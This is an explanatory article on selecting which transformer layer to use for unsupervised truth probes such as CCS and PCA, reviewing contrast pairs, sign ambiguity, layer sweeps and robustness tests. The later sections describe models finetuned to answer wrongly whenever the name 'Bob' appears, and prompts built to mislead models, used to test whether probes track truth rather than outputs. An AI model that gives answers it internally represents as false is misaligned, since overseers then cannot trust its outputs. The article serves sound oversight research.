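# Choosing which transformer layer to probe for truth when there are no labels

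## What is an unsupervised truth probe, and why must it be given a layer?

An unsupervised truth probe is a small classifier, trained without labelled examples, that uses a language model's internal activations to sort statements into true and false. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced the idea in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They worried that a model trained to imitate human text will reproduce human mistakes, and that a model trained to please human raters may produce errors the raters cannot catch. Collecting more labels does not help where people cannot tell true from false. But if the model's activations still differ between true and false statements, a probe might find that difference without labels.

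### Layers, hidden states and linear probes

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of processing steps called layers. Each layer outputs a new vector for each token, called the token's hidden state at that layer. Mid-sized models commonly have 32 layers, so a text of $T$ tokens produces $32 \times T$ hidden states. Researchers usually keep only the last token's hidden states, one per layer, because in most language models only those can contain information from the whole text.

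A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the numbers in such a vector and converts it into a probability. The technique goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which fitted a separate classifier to each layer of an image-recognition network without changing the network. Language-model researchers kept this arrangement. *LPASS* (2025), a paper on finding vulnerabilities in code, describes the typical setup as one classifier after each layer, fitted to a property whose correct values the researcher already has.

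In Alain and Bengio's image networks the choice of layer was easy. On ResNet-50, a standard photograph classifier, the probe's error fell almost continuously from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last block they probed. Later layers add no information about the photograph, but they arrange what is there so that a linear classifier can use it. Truth probes may not follow this pattern, because Alain and Bengio probed for the categories the network was trained to recognise, whereas a language model is trained mostly to predict the next token. In *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) found that probes trained with labels to detect hallucinations (fluent but false output) did best somewhere in the middle of the network, at a depth that varied with the model and the dataset.

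### Building a contrast pair

Take the question "Are cats mammals?", an example that Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) use in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. Append each of the two possible answers:

- $x^+$ = "Are cats mammals? Yes"
- $x^-$ = "Are cats mammals? No"

A contrast pair is two texts that differ only in their answer, exactly one of which is true. Whoever builds the pair doesn't need to know which. For example, one text can be a film review followed by "positive" and the other the same review followed by "negative". The researcher runs both texts through the model and records the last token's hidden state at some layer, which gives two vectors, $\phi(x^+)$ and $\phi(x^-)$.

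These vectors differ in two obvious ways. One text is true and the other false, which is the interesting difference, but one also ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". The second difference is probably much larger, and a probe could separate every pair perfectly by reading the final word and ignoring the question. Burns and colleagues therefore subtract from each vector the average of its own group:

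$$\tilde\phi(x_i^+) = \phi(x_i^+) - \mu^+, \qquad \tilde\phi(x_i^-) = \phi(x_i^-) - \mu^-$$

where $\mu^+$ is the mean over all the "Yes" texts and $\mu^-$ the mean over all the "No" texts.

In an invented example, each hidden state has two numbers, the first recording the final word and the second recording truth. The cat question gives $(5, 1)$ for "Yes" and $(-5, -1)$ for "No". A second question, "Is 22+59=237?", has the answer "No", so it gives $(5, -1)$ for "Yes" and $(-5, 1)$ for "No". The mean is $(5, 0)$ for the "Yes" group and $(-5, 0)$ for the "No" group. Subtracting each group's mean removes the final word and keeps truth, so the cat pair becomes $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$, and the arithmetic pair becomes $(0, -1)$ and $(0, 1)$.

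Truth survived the subtraction because "Yes" was the right answer to exactly half the questions. If it had been right for every question, $\mu^+$ would have been $(5, 1)$ and the subtraction would have removed truth too. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested for this problem on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with correct and incorrect candidate solutions. Unsupervised probes got significantly worse when every training solution was correct. When every training solution was incorrect, they did about as well as on balanced data, or better, which the simple example above does not predict.

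### The CCS loss

Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), the method of Burns and colleagues, fits a linear probe $p(x) = \sigma(\theta^\top \tilde\phi(x) + b)$, where $\theta$ is a list of weights, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The output is meant to be the probability that text $x$ is true. Because there are no labels, CCS trains the probe using two properties that such probabilities should have.

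The two members of a pair are negations of each other, so their probabilities should add up to 1. The consistency loss penalises departures from this:

$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \left[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\right]^2$$

A probe could satisfy it by answering 0.5 to everything. The confidence loss rules that out by asking for at least one of the two probabilities to be close to zero:

$$L_{\text{confidence}} = \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

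The unsupervised loss is the sum of the two, averaged over all pairs. Suppose a probe assigns 0.9 to "Are cats mammals? Yes" and 0.2 to "Are cats mammals? No". The consistency loss is $(0.9 - 0.8)^2 = 0.01$, the confidence loss is $0.2^2 = 0.04$, and the total is 0.05. Here is that pair beside three others, all with invented probabilities:

| $p(x^+)$ | $p(x^-)$ | Consistency | Confidence | Total |
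|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

The confidence term penalizes the noncommittal probe, and the consistency term penalizes the probe that calls everything false, so CCS needs both. To answer a question, the trained probe averages its two estimates of "Yes", $\tfrac{1}{2}\left[p(x^+) + (1 - p(x^-))\right]$, which is 0.85 for the first row. Burns and colleagues train the probe ten times from random starting weights and keep the run with the lowest loss.

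The confidence term rewards probabilities near 0 but not near 1. A probe that outputs the same value $k$ for every text has the loss $(2k-1)^2 + k^2$, which is smallest at $k = 0.4$ rather than at the neutral 0.5. Farquhar and colleagues correct this by taking the minimum over $p(x^+)$, $p(x^-)$, $1 - p(x^+)$ and $1 - p(x^-)$, so the objective called "CCS" differs slightly between some papers.

More seriously, nothing in these formulas refers to truth. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a probe can bring the loss to zero using any yes-or-no property of the questions, by outputting that property for $x^+$ and its opposite for $x^-$. Whether CCS finds truth or another property therefore depends on what is easy to find in the hidden states, which differ at every layer.

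### The PCA probe and the supervised ceiling

The PCA probe replaces a loss function of this kind with principal component analysis, a standard technique for finding the direction along which a set of points varies most. It applies the technique to the differences $\tilde\phi(x_i^+) - \tilde\phi(x_i^-)$, one for each pair, then splits the questions into two groups by the sign of their difference along that direction. In the two-number example the differences are $(0, 2)$ and $(0, -2)$, so the direction is the truth coordinate. The method works to the extent that truth accounts for much of the variation among the differences, which is what researchers in this area mean by a salient feature.

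Burns and colleagues found that the PCA probe averaged 70.1% accuracy and CCS 71.2% across ten datasets and five models, a small difference for methods with such different rationales. Farquhar and colleagues also found that the two tend to make the same predictions, and concluded that the probes' performance owes much to the contrast pairs and rather little to the consistency loss.

For comparison, Burns and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, a supervised linear classifier, to the same hidden states using the true answers. It reached 83.7% accuracy. This supervised ceiling helps distinguish two kinds of failure. An unsupervised probe that does badly at a layer with a high ceiling has failed to find truth that was linearly readable. If the ceiling is low, there is little at that layer for an unsupervised linear probe to find. Farquhar and colleagues also add a floor, which is the performance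 of an untrained probe with random weights.

### Which group is the true one?

The first and last rows of the table have identical losses but give opposite answers. CCS can separate the questions into two groups, but its loss doesn't determine which group is "Yes". This problem, called sign ambiguity, also affects the PCA probe, because reversing the direction of greatest variance doesn't change the variance along it.

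The usual remedy is to use the test labels to choose the probe's orientation. Burns and colleagues score the test set under both possible labelings and report the higher accuracy. Canavan and colleagues do the equivalent with AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen true item a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC of 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. Reversing a probe turns an AUROC of 0.3 into 0.7, so picking the better orientation guarantees at least 0.5.

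This uses labels only a little, but it slightly raises the measured accuracy. On a test set of 400 questions, a probe with random outputs will average about 52% under the better-of-two rule instead of 50%. Burns and colleagues sketch a way to choose the sign without labels. Suppose the probe puts "cats are mammals" and "22+59=237" in different groups. If the grouping follows truth, one statement is true and the other false, so joining them with "and" must give a false statement. The group that the joined statement falls into is therefore the false one. They present this as a method that works in principle, and it requires a model that represents the truth of compound statements as well as simple ones.

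### Thirty-two layers, thirty-two probes

The means, losses and principal component described so far all come from hidden states at a single layer. In the pseudocode of Burns and colleagues, the user supplies the layer index along with the model and the pairs. Their main results use the last layer "for simplicity". A model with 32 layers therefore yields 32 CCS probes, each with its own direction and its own undetermined sign. These probes can disagree about the same question, and the method contains no rule for choosing which to trust.

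With labels the decision would be trivial. Let $A(\ell)$ be the accuracy or AUROC of the probe at layer $\ell$ on labelled test questions. The oracle layer $\ell^*$ is the one where $A(\ell)$ is highest. If some rule picks layer $\hat\ell$ instead, its selection gap is

$$A(\ell^*) - A(\hat\ell)$$

If the best probe is at layer 14, with an AUROC of 0.86, and a rule selects layer 20, where the AUROC is 0.79, the selection gap is 0.07. Even if the rule always selected the oracle layer, making the gap zero, the probe there could still fall well short of the supervised ceiling, the AUROC of a probe trained with labels.

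The term "oracle" comes from research on domain generalization, where a classifier learns from some sources of data and is tested on a source it has never seen. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, argued that a domain generalization algorithm is incomplete until its inventors specify how to choose its settings. They allowed results tuned on the test source as a research aid, provided that researchers label them as oracle results and limit how often they consult the test data. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) measured the difference in test accuracy between oracle selection and ordinary selection, and treated it as possible leakage of test information. The selection gap is the same difference, measured for the choice of layer instead of the choice of settings.

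The demand for completeness largely applies to truth probes too, as does the caution about oracle scores. Choosing the best of many noisy scores inflates the result. If the answers of 32 probes to 400 questions were all independent coin flips, the best probe would typically score about 56%, with its sign chosen to give the higher accuracy. Neighbouring layers in real models are similar, so the inflation should be smaller in practice, but part of any selection gap may be due to luck at the oracle layer rather than a fault in the rule.

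### What "without labels" can mean

Papers on unsupervised probes use labels in different places, and a layer rule that is legitimate in one setting may be cheating in another.

In the strictest setting, the researcher has only a model and a set of unlabelled questions, and must choose the layer and the sign from those. A looser setting allows labels from another task. Canavan and colleagues formalise this as an unlabelled hard set, which is the task of interest, and a labelled set of much easier questions. A researcher could pick the layer where the probe does best on the easy questions, but this assumes that the same layer will work for the hard ones, which can't be checked without labels for the hard set.

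Researchers can also use labels only for evaluation. They fix the probe, its sign and its layer before checking the results against the labels. This can be combined with either of the other settings, and nobody could measure a selection gap without it. Canavan and colleagues note that even these labels would not exist for real tasks beyond human ability, where a bad probe might go unnoticed until it failed catastrophically.

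In practice, these settings can overlap. The same paper takes its probes from the layer where CCS performs best on unmodified GSM8K, which requires GSM8K answers, and then tests them on altered versions of GSM8K and on unrelated data. The labels used to choose the layer therefore came from a different task than the unrelated data, but from data very close to the altered GSM8K test. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) fits none of the three settings. Its procedure fits a labelled classifier at every layer, scores each by AUROC on held-back portions of the labelled data, and averages the predictions of the best five. This replaces oracle selection on test data, but ranking the layers still requires correct labels for the task at hand.

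## How does the accuracy of unsupervised truth probes change with depth?

In a layer sweep, researchers train a separate probe at each layer and plot its accuracy against depth. Sweeps are common for supervised probes but rare for unsupervised ones. The two most informative unsupervised sweeps, a CCS sweep from 2022 and a PCA sweep from 2025, give different impressions of accuracy in the late layers.

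### The original CCS sweep

Burns and colleagues trained CCS at every second layer of six models, separately on each of ten datasets, and averaged the accuracies. They repeated the sweep with logistic regression, which gives a supervised ceiling at each depth. In two of the models, T5 and UnifiedQA, CCS did better in the middle of the network than at the end. Burns and colleagues took this as evidence that CCS does more than recover the model's output. The last layer comes right before the output, so a probe that only recovered the output should do best there.

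T5 and UnifiedQA are encoder-decoder models, in which one stack of layers (the encoder) reads the text and another (the decoder) produces the answer. The "middle" of these networks is therefore roughly the end of the encoder. Burns and colleagues count the encoder's states as intermediate, and note that for UnifiedQA these were also more robust to misleading prompts. Most current language models have only a decoder. Of the six models, only GPT-J has that design, so it's unclear how far the result generalizes.

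The main results of the same paper show how large the gap between unsupervised and supervised probes can be at a single depth. These are average accuracies in percent at the last layer, which means the encoder's last layer for T5 and UnifiedQA and the decoder's for T0:

| Model | Design | PCA probe | CCS | Supervised ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | encoder only | 65.7 | 62.1 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | encoder only | 77.0 | 78.5 | 86.1 |
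| GPT-J | decoder only | 60.8 | 61.7 | 78.1 |
| T5 | encoder-decoder | 68.3 | 71.5 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | encoder-decoder | 78.8 | 82.1 | 89.8 |
| T0 | encoder-decoder | 65.3 | 77.6 | 90.5 |

The supervised ceiling for GPT-J's last layer was 78.1%, but CCS reached only 61.7%. The shortfall was less than half as large for DeBERTa and UnifiedQA. So a high supervised ceiling doesn't guarantee that CCS will work well on a layer. T0's row is not a fair test of the probes because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets.

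Averaging over datasets can also hide sudden jumps in accuracy. Suppose CCS jumped from 50% to 90% at a single layer on each of the ten datasets, but at a different layer each time. The average would rise by 4 points at each of those ten layers, which would look like gradual improvement.

### A sudden jump in PCA probes

Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, probed every layer of models from two decoder-only families, Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1. They used MT-Bench, a dataset in which human judges compare two chatbot answers to the same question. Each text in a contrast pair contains both answers and ends with a sentence naming one of them as better, so the two texts differ only in whether the last token is "1" or "2". The answer that most judges preferred counts as correct. The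 probes therefore target human preference rather than factual truth, and the judges agreed with each other only about 80% of the time.

The supervised probes improved smoothly and were near their best by 40–50% of the way through the network. The PCA probes instead started at an F1 score of roughly 0.5 and then jumped to a maximum of roughly 0.8. (F1 combines the share of a probe's positive predictions that are right with the share of positive cases it finds. On balanced data, guessing gives about 0.5.) The jump always came in the first half of the network, and within each model family it came earlier in the larger models. After that, the PCA probes stayed good and were still at their best at the last layer, where supervised probes also scored roughly 0.8.

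Maiya and colleagues attribute the difference to salience, which a PCA probe depends on and a supervised probe doesn't. They speculate that larger models make the feature dominant earlier because they have more representational capacity.

Another experiment by Maiya and colleagues fits the salience explanation. They trained probes on six datasets, using the last layer of Llama 3.1 70B, and compared the probes' directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Most pairs of PCA directions had an absolute similarity above 0.7, while the similarities between supervised directions clustered around 0. At that depth, PCA seems to find much the same dominant feature whatever the task. It's less clear that the model uses this feature, because deleting a probe's direction from the activations at every layer changed the model's own F1 as a judge by at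 most 0.03.

### How gradual growth in truth produces a jump

A model with two features shows why the supervised curve can be smooth while the PCA curve jumps. Suppose that each contrast-pair difference has one coordinate for truth and one for a distractor, some other yes-or-no property such as whether a character in the prompt favours "Yes". For question $i$ the difference is

$$d_i = (a\,t_i + \varepsilon_i,\;\; b\,s_i + \eta_i)$$

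Here $t_i$ is $1$ if the right answer is "Yes" and $-1$ if it is "No". The distractor $s_i$ is also $1$ or $-1$, equally often and independently of $t_i$. The constants $a$ and $b$ are the strengths of truth and the distractor, and $\varepsilon_i$ and $\eta_i$ are independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation 1.

The variance is $a^2 + 1$ along the truth coordinate and $b^2 + 1$ along the distractor coordinate, and the two are uncorrelated, so the first principal component lies along the coordinate with the larger variance. If $a > b$, the PCA probe uses the truth coordinate. It errs only when noise pushes that coordinate across zero, so its accuracy is $\Phi(a)$, the probability that a standard normal variable is less than $a$. If $a < b$, the probe uses the distractor coordinate and its accuracy is 50%.

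A supervised probe with enough labels always reads the truth coordinate, so it scores $\Phi(a)$ in both cases. Now let the distractor stay at $b = 1.5$ while truth grows from layer to layer:

| Strength of truth $a$ | Supervised probe | PCA probe |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 84% | 50% |
| 1.4 | 92% | 50% |
| 1.6 | 95% | 95% |
| 2.0 | 98% | 98% |

Between $a = 1.4$ and $a = 1.6$, the supervised probe gains about 3 points and the PCA probe gains 45. The PCA probe gains so much because the truth signal, which grows only a little at that depth, becomes slightly stronger than the distractor.

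With a finite number of pairs, the jump is a little less abrupt. When $a$ and $b$ are nearly equal, chance correlations in the sample can tilt the first principal component away from both coordinates. In the extreme case, the component lies at 45 degrees to both. If $a = b = 1.5$, the probe is then right on 98% of the questions where truth and the distractor agree, because the two add up, and on 50% of those where they disagree, because they cancel, for an average of 74%. A sweep might therefore include one or two layers with accuracy partway up the jump.

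If the example's four rows are successive layers, with the oracle layer last, a rule that picks the third layer has a selection gap of 3 points, and a rule that picks the second has a gap of 48. It's much safer to go slightly too deep than slightly too shallow if the curve stays flat after this jump between the second and third layers, as it did on MT-Bench. A supervised sweep is a poor guide to where the jump is, since the supervised probe already scores 92% at the layer just before it.

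However, the distractor in this model could grow again in the late layers and become larger than truth. The PCA probe would then fall back to 50% accuracy, while the supervised probe stayed at 98%. A similar effect could explain why accuracy was lower at the end of the network for T5 and UnifiedQA, but the averaged curves can't confirm it.

### Truth overtaking a distractor in real models

In the two-feature model, truth starts out weaker than some distractor and then becomes stronger than it. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found such a crossing between truth and negation. It tracked two directions, $t_G$ and $t_P$, that Bürger and colleagues described in 2024. Along $t_G$, true statements lie on one side and false ones on the other, whether or not the sentence contains "not". Along $t_P$, negation swaps the sides, so "Paris is in France" (true) falls on the same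 side as "Paris is not in France" (false).

A probe that reads $t_P$ could label every affirmative statement correctly and every negated statement incorrectly, for 50% accuracy on an even mixture. This makes $t_P$ a distractor in the sense of the two-feature model. In the early layers, $t_P$ accounted for most of the truth-related variance. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, $t_G$ and $t_P$ each accounted for about a third. By layer 16, $t_G$ accounted for more than $t_P$, whose share was declining.

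This is good evidence that one feature can become stronger than another in the middle of a network, but it doesn't directly show a PCA probe switching from one feature to another. Finding $t_G$ and $t_P$ requires labels, and the shares include only truth-related variance. A PCA probe responds to all variance, so another feature could still be stronger than $t_G$ at layer 16.

The strength of the distractors also depends on the text. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) applied PCA at different depths of the 32-layer LLaMA-3.1-8B. On short templated statements about cities, the true and false groups began to separate at layer 8, were almost linearly separable by layer 14 and remained distinct through the last layer. On open-domain claims, PCA showed no clear division between true and false. The paper attributes this to vocabulary and grammar, which account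 for most of the variance in longer sentences, so the top components follow them instead of truth.

These PCA plots used whole statements. Contrast pairs should reduce the problem, because taking the difference within each pair removes much of the shared wording, but some distractors remain. If a more complicated dataset makes $b$ larger, $a$ has to grow further before truth becomes dominant, so the jump moves deeper or never happens. This makes it hard to choose a layer on easy labelled questions and reuse it on hard unlabelled ones. For example, a PCA probe that works at layer 14 on city names might be picking up a different feature at that layer on scientific claims.

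### CCS sweeps since 2022

A more recent CCS sweep appears in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), which used CCS as a baseline for another label-free method, called ICM. CCS accuracy varied significantly by layer. The paper gives CCS the benefit of the doubt by reporting its accuracy at the best layer and with the better of its two possible signs:

| Dataset | CCS at its oracle layer | ICM |
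|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 67.0% | 77.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 63.0% | 90.9% |
| Alpaca | 53.0% | 68.0% |

The middle column shows the highest accuracy any layer rule could have reached with these probes. Choosing the layer well could help on GSM8K and TruthfulQA, but barely on Alpaca, where the best layer was only 3 points above guessing. Even that margin could be luck if the test set was small. Almost any rule might well have a selection gap close to zero on Alpaca, so a small gap there would not be evidence that the rule is good.

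CCS can also give different results from run to run at the same layer. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) ran CCS 100 times at the middle layer of Gemma 3, where supervised analysis had found reliable representations of factuality. In 70 of the runs, the probe classified at least 90% of held-out factual questions correctly. If a sweep trains CCS only once per layer, a dip in accuracy could therefore come from a bad layer or a bad run. Burns and colleagues keep the lowest-loss run out of ten to deal with this, but that works only if low loss goes with high accuracy.

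Newer work on CCS doesn't always include a layer sweep. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) reanalyses the method on nine datasets but uses layer 16 of Llama-2-7b throughout. There is still no published CCS sweep that covers many current models and reports each dataset separately in enough detail to tell a jump in accuracy from a gradual rise.

### Where supervised probes peak

Supervised layer sweeps are more common, but they only show where truth is readable, not where it becomes dominant. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) trained four kinds of probe, including logistic regression and a small neural network, to classify statements as true or false. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers for every model and dataset tested.

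"Middle" covers a fairly wide range. Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, compared three chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using copies with weights compressed to 4 bits. For each prompt he paired a truthful answer with a hallucinated one, and he trained probes on the last token of the answer at every layer (he calls layers "blocks"). The best layer for a linear probe, with its AUROC in brackets, was as follows:

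| Dataset | Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) | Mistral-7B (32 layers) | Qwen2.5-7B (28 layers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 13 (0.914) | 16 (0.904) | 19 (0.915) |
| HaluEval-QA | 15 (0.998) | 18 (0.998) | 19 (0.997) |
| FEVER | 17 (0.955) | 14 (0.960) | 20 (0.921) |
| Synthetic facts | 32 (1.00) | 18 (0.998) | 17 (1.00) |

On the three natural-language datasets, Aiersilan reports that accuracy peaks in layers 13–18 of 32 for Llama and Mistral (about 41–56% of the depth) and layers 19–25 of 28 for Qwen (about 68–89%). A researcher who applied the midpoint rule from Llama to Qwen would choose layer 14, five layers before Qwen's peak band begins.

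Some of these numbers are less precise than they look. The upper end of Qwen's band, layer 25, comes from a small neural network on HaluEval-QA. The linear probe on the same data peaked at layer 19, with an AUROC only 0.001 lower. On the synthetic dataset of simple facts, such as capital cities and chemical symbols, AUROC reaches 1.00 over several late layers, so Llama's peak at layer 32 is arbitrary. Each dataset has at most 400 items, with a fifth of them held out for testing. With about 80 test items, an AUROC of 0.91 has a standard error of roughly 0.03. Comparisons between neighbouring layers are less noisy because they share the same test items, but the difference between a peak at layer 13 and one at layer 15 probably doesn't mean much.

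The supervised probes' AUROC rose through the early layers, reached a plateau and fell slightly near the output. On HaluEval-QA, Llama's plateau at about 0.998 ran from roughly layer 12 to layer 24. Aiersilan estimates that using one fixed layer per model (about 15 for Llama, 16 for Mistral and 20 for Qwen) would lower AUROC by at most 0.02 compared with using the best layer for each dataset. The choice of layer therefore matters little for a supervised probe after the early layers. This may not hold for an unsupervised probe, because a supervised plateau can begin at a layer where a distractor is still stronger than truth.

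The best depth can also vary by task within a model. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* measured the distance between the true and false groups relative to the spread within each group, and found that this ratio peaked at different layers for different tasks.

Which tokens the probe reads can matter too. In *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained supervised probes to find errors in individual sentences of a model's written-out reasoning. They used a weighted average of all the tokens in a sentence, with more weight on later ones, instead of the last token alone. Intermediate layers were still the best in all three models, but the gap between layers was relatively small, even for very shallow ones.

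Lu and colleagues suggest that the later tokens of a sentence inherit information that earlier tokens formed at deeper layers. In a standard transformer, a hidden state at layer 2 depends on the text and on the states at layer 1, so anything computed at layer 20 can affect it only through the words the model has already written. It's also possible that the wording of a sentence often reveals the error, and a shallow probe could detect such wording without reading any representation of truth.

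### A score that barely depends on the layer

Depth seems to matter little for HIDE, a label-free method for detecting hallucinations that has no probe to train. In *HIDE and Seek*, Chatterjee, Goel and Chakraborty (2025) hypothesize that when a model hallucinates, its hidden states for the answer depend less on its hidden states for the question. HIDE measures this dependence at one layer and treats a low score as a sign of hallucination. They tested all 32 layers of Llama-3-8B and all 42 of Gemma-2-9B on two question-answering datasets, and AUROC was nearly flat across layers, with a mild peak near the midpoint. At the default middle layer, HIDE's AUROC on Llama-3-8B was about 0.77 on SQuAD and 0.79 on Natural Questions.

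HIDE doesn't look for a truth direction, so it has no need for truth to be the most salient feature. That alone could make it less sensitive to depth than a PCA probe. But its formula suggests a less interesting reason for the flat curve. HIDE selects $n$ tokens from the question and $n$ from the answer, where $n$ is 20 or the length of the shorter text, whichever is smaller. Within each text it measures the similarity of every two hidden states $x$ and $x'$ by

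$$k(x, x') = e^{-\gamma \lVert x - x' \rVert^2}$$

and then combines the similarities from the two texts into a score. Chatterjee and colleagues found that performance on Llama-3-8B was stable for values of $\gamma$ from $10^{-3}$ down to $10^{-9}$. At $10^{-9}$, two hidden states would have to be about 10,000 units apart for their similarity to fall from 1 to 0.9. Distances in a model of this size are probably much smaller, so practically every similarity is close to 1. Setting them all to 1 in HIDE's formula gives

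$$\text{score} \approx \frac{n-1}{n^2}$$

This approximation doesn't depend on the hidden states. The score is 0.25 for two tokens, 0.11 for eight and 0.05 for twenty. When the question is longer than the answer, the score therefore mostly measures the answer's length, which is the same at every layer. The scores that Chatterjee and colleagues report for Llama-3-8B range from 0 to 0.25, as expected from the approximation. Length could also be a useful signal on their datasets, because they mark an answer as correct when it closely resembles a reference answer, and a long answer is less likely to resemble a short reference. If their default setting behaves the same way, HIDE's flat curve is weak evidence that truth is equally easy to find at every depth.

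## Which depth reflects what the model knows rather than what the prompt suggests?

On ordinary prompts, the model's answer is usually the true one, so a probe that only predicts the model's answer will score well even though it is useless for catching the model's mistakes. A layer where such a probe works well may therefore be a poor choice for finding the truth.

Suppose a model answers 80% of ordinary questions correctly, but only 30% after a prompt that pushes it towards wrong answers. A probe near the output that copies the model's answer scores 80% on the ordinary prompts and 30% on the misleading ones. A middle-layer probe that tracks the truth imperfectly might score 77% on both. A layer sweep on ordinary prompts would select the copying probe, which scores 47 points lower than the middle-layer probe on the misleading prompts. To tell the two probes apart, researchers need text in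 which the truth differs from the model's answer, or from an opinion in the prompt.

### A misleading prefix

Burns and colleagues put a list of absurdly answered questions in front of the real one. According to the list, telescopes work by eye beams and the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. The hope was that a model which imitates its context would go on to answer the real question wrongly. In five of the six models, zero-shot accuracy (the accuracy of the model's own answers, given no worked examples) moved by about 3 points or less. In UnifiedQA it fell by 9.5 points. These are UnifiedQA's average accuracies in percent:

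| Method | Ordinary prompt | With prefix |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 80.4 | 70.9 |
| CCS on encoder states | 82.1 | 83.8 |
| CCS on decoder states | 81.0 | 73.5 |
| PCA probe on encoder states | 78.8 | 76.7 |
| Supervised ceiling, encoder states | 89.8 | 90.1 |

The two CCS probes are about 1 point apart on ordinary prompts, which gives no sign that either position is safer. The gap grows to 10 points with the prefix, and the decoder probe drops almost as much as the model's own answers do.

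The encoder and decoder probes differ in input as well as depth, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of depth. For the encoder probe, the encoder processes the question and the candidate answer together. For the decoder probe, the encoder processes only the question and the decoder processes the answer.

It's also unclear whether the prefix misled the model or just confused it, because a prefix with correct answers had a similar effect. Without the prefix, UnifiedQA's most probable next words on film reviews were "positive" and "negative". With the prefix, they were mostly irrelevant to the review, and many were numbers, like several of the answers in the prefix.

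Another experiment in the same paper shows that even the last layer can contain information beyond the model's answer. Burns and colleagues gave DeBERTa, a model trained to fill in missing words, prompts that stated a sentiment and then quoted the review. This put the candidate answer in the middle of the text, so the model's output at the final token was mostly unrelated to it. CCS on the final token reached 93.7% accuracy, against 71.6% for a method based on the model's outputs. So a late layer may be risky mainly at the token where the model is about to answer.

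### Models trained to err for "Bob"

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) ran a more controlled test in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They finetuned models (trained them further on a narrow task) to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a systematic error when it contained "Bob". In the addition task, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. For 23 + 45, the model should accept 68 for Alice and 78 for Bob. They finetuned eight base models on each of twelve such tasks, producing 96 "quirky" models.

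Mallen and colleagues then trained linear probes at every layer on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. On Alice's prompts, the correct answer and the model's output are the same, so a probe could learn to predict either. The two differ on Bob's prompts, so a probe's errors there show which one it learned.

Logistic regression probes from early layers gave little signal of any kind. Probes from the middle layers mostly kept predicting the truth on Bob's prompts, while probes from later layers were less predictable and sometimes followed Bob's answer.

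The late layers still encoded the truth. A final-layer probe trained with true labels on Bob's prompts reached an AUROC of 0.862, almost the same as the 0.867 on Alice's. But a late-layer probe trained on Alice's prompts can learn a direction that stops tracking truth when the name changes. A high supervised AUROC at a layer therefore doesn't guarantee that a probe trained there on trustworthy text will work on untrustworthy text.

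### How much of the truth the probes recovered

The hardest test combined two changes. The probes trained on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and had to judge the hardest quarter of Bob's. Mallen and colleagues scored each probe by how far it closed the gap between a floor and a ceiling:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{AUROC} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

The floor, 0.53 on average, is the score of a final-layer probe trained to predict Bob's answers on Bob's prompts. The ceiling, 0.87, is the score of a final-layer probe trained with true labels on Alice's prompts. All the results below come from a layer chosen with the help of labels:

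| Probe | Trained on Alice's easy questions | Trained on all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 75% | – |
| Difference in means on contrast pairs | 72% | – |
| Logistic regression on single prompts | 68% | – |
| CCS | 54% | 15% |
| PCA probe | 54% | 36% |

A difference-in-means probe uses the direction from the average false example to the average true one. The best supervised probe recovered 75%, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.79, and it recovered 89% without the added jump in difficulty. CCS and PCA recovered 54%, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.71.

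The last column is more worrying. Training CCS directly on Bob's hard questions, which is possible because it needs no labels, lowered its AUROC to about 0.58, even though Mallen and colleagues used true labels to settle its sign. They conclude that CCS and PCA don't benefit directly from being unsupervised. The two-feature model of the previous section suggests a reason. Alice's easy questions contain little besides truth for the probe to pick up, but mixing in Bob's prompts adds variation unrelated to truth.

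Varying the wording had an even larger effect. When Mallen and colleagues phrased the questions for Mistral 7B in ten or more different ways, recovery fell from 67% to −1% for CCS and from 59% to 6% for the PCA probe, even when the probes were trained only on Alice's easy questions. Recovery for logistic regression on contrast pairs fell only from 87% to 83%. Ending every prompt with the same question about factual correctness raised recovery to 52% for CCS and 64% for PCA.

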